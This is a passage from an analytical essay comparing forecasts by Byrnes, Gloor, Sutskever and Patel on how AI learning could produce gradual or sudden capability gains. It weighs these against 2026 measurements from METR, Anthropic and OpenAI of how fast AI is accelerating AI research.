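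Byrnes's reply changes what his forecast means. If an AI counts as impressive only when it does something language models can't, then the better language models get, the later in its development the new AI reaches that point. Less research then remains, even if the new algorithm improves at the same pace, but the jump over the best existing AI is also smaller. So whether a gap of 30 person-years would be a large discontinuity also depends on how good language models have become by then.

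#### The example of the Riemann hypothesis

One objection to Byrnes is that if a much better learning algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier, but gave some exceptions, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentioned that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, even though a proof would bring $1 million and lasting fame, and he supposed this was just because it was hard.

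That example is now out of date, because mathematicians have had a proof, found with AI, since November 2026. Byrnes's narrow point still holds, because a result that many people badly wanted stayed out of reach for 167 years after Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. Byrnes also suggested that billions of dollars might not have been enough to solve it. The billions that companies spent on AI were not aimed at this problem in particular, but they helped to solve it within a year and a half of his essay.

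The proof is stronger evidence against another of his predictions. Byrnes expected language models to help with the search for a new algorithm only in the way that other research tools do, such as Google and PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. AI that can help settle a question that had been open for 167 years may well help to find a better learning algorithm. The discovery would then come out of a gradual speed-up in AI research, and several companies with similar AI might make it at about the same time. Byrnes wrote that he wasn't sure he would care, because his concern is what happens after the new algorithm arrives. That is reasonable if the question is how dangerous the new AI would be, but a gradual speed-up would make a big difference to how much warning people get.

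Success in mathematics may not carry over completely to designing learning algorithms. A computer can check every line of a proof, but a small test of a learning algorithm may not show how it would perform with far more data and computing power.

#### Byrnes's update

Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. In a February 2026 interview on the podcast Doom Debates, he withdrew the word because it suggests that they will stop improving. He compared them to chess programs, which haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He still thinks that language models will never match the human brain in some respects. He said he had never made a firm prediction about how far they would get, but that if he had been forced to guess, their abilities would have surprised him.

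Byrnes now expects language models to struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data. His host objected that this limit may not matter much if the models can already program almost anything. Byrnes agreed that there is so much code on the internet that most programming resembles something the models have seen.

This makes the claim hard to test. When a model succeeds at a task, one can always say that the task was less novel than it looked. Byrnes's 2025 essay contains a more definite test. He expected that no language model would ever write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would be wrong about language models.

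### A 15-year-old that can learn any job

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a gentler version of the idea in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared superintelligence to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student that knows little but can learn any job. Its developers would release it gradually, and it would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one.

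At fifteen, Sutskever's student is between the two ages in Gloor's thought experiment, but it is in a much easier position than Gloor's copies. Teachers, colleagues and customers would tell it what to learn and complain when it got things wrong. It would need to learn quickly, but it could manage with less of the judgment that Gloor thought decisive. A learner could therefore transform the economy without being able to plan a thousand years of study.

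Gradual release might not slow change for long. If a job takes a person five years to master and the AI learns ten times as fast, it would need six months, and separate copies could learn a thousand different jobs in that time. An employer would see steady improvement, but the economy would change more in half a year than it normally does in decades.

In the same interview, Patel suggested that pooling what many copies learn could produce superintelligence even if no AI ever improved its own software. A million copies working for one day gain as much experience as one person would in about 4,000 working years. A single model that kept all of it would gain the equivalent of 100 careers every day, or one career a day if it kept only 1%.

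Pooling works best when the copies learn different things, as a copy in a hospital and a copy in a shipyard would. But as the Hanabi experiment showed, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them might all learn the same wrong thing from their work, and pooling would not correct it.

Weak forms of pooling already exist, since developers can use what they learn from one model's use to train the next. This process is slow and loses most of what happened in each conversation. If developers improve it gradually, its benefits should grow gradually too. A jump is more likely if someone finds a good method when hundreds of millions of people already use the system. Those users would be another overhang, because the first model with the new method would immediately start learning from all of them.

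These ideas overlap, but they place the missing part in different places.

| Forecaster | What AI still lacks | How its ability would grow | Where a jump could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloor | Good enough judgment about what and how to learn | It improves its own thinking as it reads | A threshold, which a model might cross in ordinary training |
| Byrnes | A learning algorithm like the cortex's | It works things out for itself, with little imitation | The last few person-years of research |
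| Sutskever | The ability to learn as well as a person does | It practises each job | The first release of such a learner, which he would make gradual |
| Patel | A good way to combine what copies learn | Every copy adds its experience to a shared model | Adding the method to a system that is already widely used |

Only Byrnes's forecast requires a new algorithm. Gloor's learner learns as much as it can from existing culture, while Patel's creates new knowledge by doing work that nobody has written down.

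### Learning that lasts

All four ideas depend on continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a system is deployed. Developers have several partial substitutes. An AI agent can write notes and read them before its next task, or search records of its earlier work. They can also retrain the model on examples of what it did well, or let it write its own training material, as SEAL does.

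A model that reads well can get a lot from good notes. But someone has to decide what to write down, and the notes pile up. A surgeon with ten years of practice also has skills that a beginner could not get from any notebook. Better notes and frequent retraining might gradually give AI the equivalent of that experience, in which case continual learning would arrive as a long series of improvements. Or they might reach a limit that only a new design can overcome, as Byrnes expects.

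It is hard to compare how quickly people and models learn because both draw on earlier experience, and a similar problem makes Byrnes's claim about novelty hard to test. On Doom Debates, Byrnes described a language model's training data as tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth, while his host noted that a person learns to drive in a few hours of lessons. But that person has already spent at least 15 years looking at roads and handling objects. Similarly, a model that learns a new programming language from one page of instructions benefits from everything it has read about other languages. Counting only the lessons or the page understates how much experience the learner drew on.

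Harlow's experiments with monkeys suggest a fairer comparison. After a model's training has ended, researchers could invent a long series of unfamiliar tasks, give it to both the model and people, and count how many attempts each learner needs to reach a fixed standard. The first few tasks would show how quickly each one learns. A fall in the number of attempts over the series would show that a learner is also learning how to learn. Researchers could then run the series on each new model to see whether that skill improves gradually.

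### A step, a bend or a steady slope

The best recent measurements of AI progress come from a different kind of test, in which METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

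A company that progresses at 1.9 times its old rate for a year ends up 0.9 years ahead of its old trend. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the lead would be 1.8 years, far less than the ten-year leaps that AI Impacts concentrates on. AI could still get that far ahead without any one big release if the rate of progress kept doubling. At twice the old rate in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, the lead would be one year after the first year, four after the second and 11 after the third.

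After a step, AI stays a fixed distance ahead of its old trend, but after a bend it keeps pulling away. The two look the same if one sees only the beginning and end of the year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a step at its model Mythos, with the old rate of progress before and after. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) He thinks the company's unreleased models rule out a step because they continue to pull away from the old trend. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

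The Anthropic data look more like a change in the rate of progress than a sudden jump. The estimated speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the figure for all developers may be lower than Anthropic's because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

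AI progress had already sped up once, at about the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The first reasoning models came out that September, and Epoch AI reports that the best score has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Training models to reason helped them use what they had already read, which is one of the things Gloor had in mind. This training made progress faster, but the scores show no sign that it caused a sudden jump.

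#### What the speed-up comes from

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not extend to more complex work.

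Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much help researchers would need from AI to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. She first separated progress due to better methods from progress due to more computation. If each had supplied half of past progress, and computation kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods had supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she used a range of two to three times.

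Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight,

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments follows its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra guessed that the true figure was now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

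This calculation suggests that Gloor's idea would be hard to test with such data. If an AI suddenly became a hundred times more productive as a researcher, the search for better methods in Cotra's model would go ten times as fast. AI capability would then start to rise faster, but it would not jump. A bend in the capability index could therefore come from either a sudden or a gradual gain in the AI's skill. An AI that improved just by reading and thinking could avoid this limit, because it would not have to wait for experiments.

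The published figures give no evidence that Anthropic's AI is doing that. AI speeds up the company's research mainly by helping its researchers build the next model, which then helps them in turn. This is the standard account of AI improving AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The capability index measures what finished models can do, so a model that learned no better than its predecessor could still score higher because its developers had trained it better.

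#### Measurements at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on the same question. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. This judgment is close to the skill Gloor considered scarce, although a company might also leave such decisions to people for safety.

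The second, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

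Doubling a success rate in seven months fits the earlier model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, even though it sounds abrupt. In that model, both changes mean that the failure rate roughly halved, falling by a factor of 1.9 in each case. Ord estimated in 2025, from a different set of tasks, that it halved about every seven months. OpenAI's agents therefore seem to have improved at about the same pace as the older trend.

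The fit is imperfect. If the failure rate were constant, agents that completed 46% of the shorter tasks should have completed only about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. The risk of failure may decline as a task goes on, as Ord later concluded, or researchers may have given agents easier long tasks. OpenAI warned that researchers might have changed what they assigned, so the figures do not isolate changes in ability. Data from two dates also cannot show whether success rose steadily or mostly in a single month.

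Success varied widely with the type of work, and was 79% for watching training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If a single learning skill determined everything an agent could do, the differences might be smaller, at least once agents had time to learn each job. But these agents worked on separate tasks for a few hours, and the figures do not show whether they did the tenth task of a given kind better than the first. OpenAI could measure that fairly easily by giving agents a series of similar tasks, with and without access to what they had learned.

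### Two forecasts from November 2026

These results have persuaded some people that little time is left. Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz noted that Greenblatt, Byrnes's critic, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. So someone can be right that progress will be gradual and still underestimate its speed.

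Patel shortened his forecast in the same month. In 2025 he had argued that AI's inability to learn on the job was a major obstacle, and earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade or more away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

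Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was more cautious in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. He still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, about two years away. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. His two forecasts concern somewhat different events, since AI could surpass every expert years before it automated all work.

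Neither forecast requires a threshold in learning, but one would affect which forecast is closer to right. Mathematics has a large written record and quick, reliable checks. In many other fields, the important knowledge is in people's heads or must come from slow experiments. If AI becomes good at learning from whatever experience it gets, it could move from mathematics to those fields quickly, and Patel's dates would look reasonable. If developers have to collect data and build tests for each field separately, progress is likely to spread more slowly, even if AI keeps solving famous problems in mathematics.
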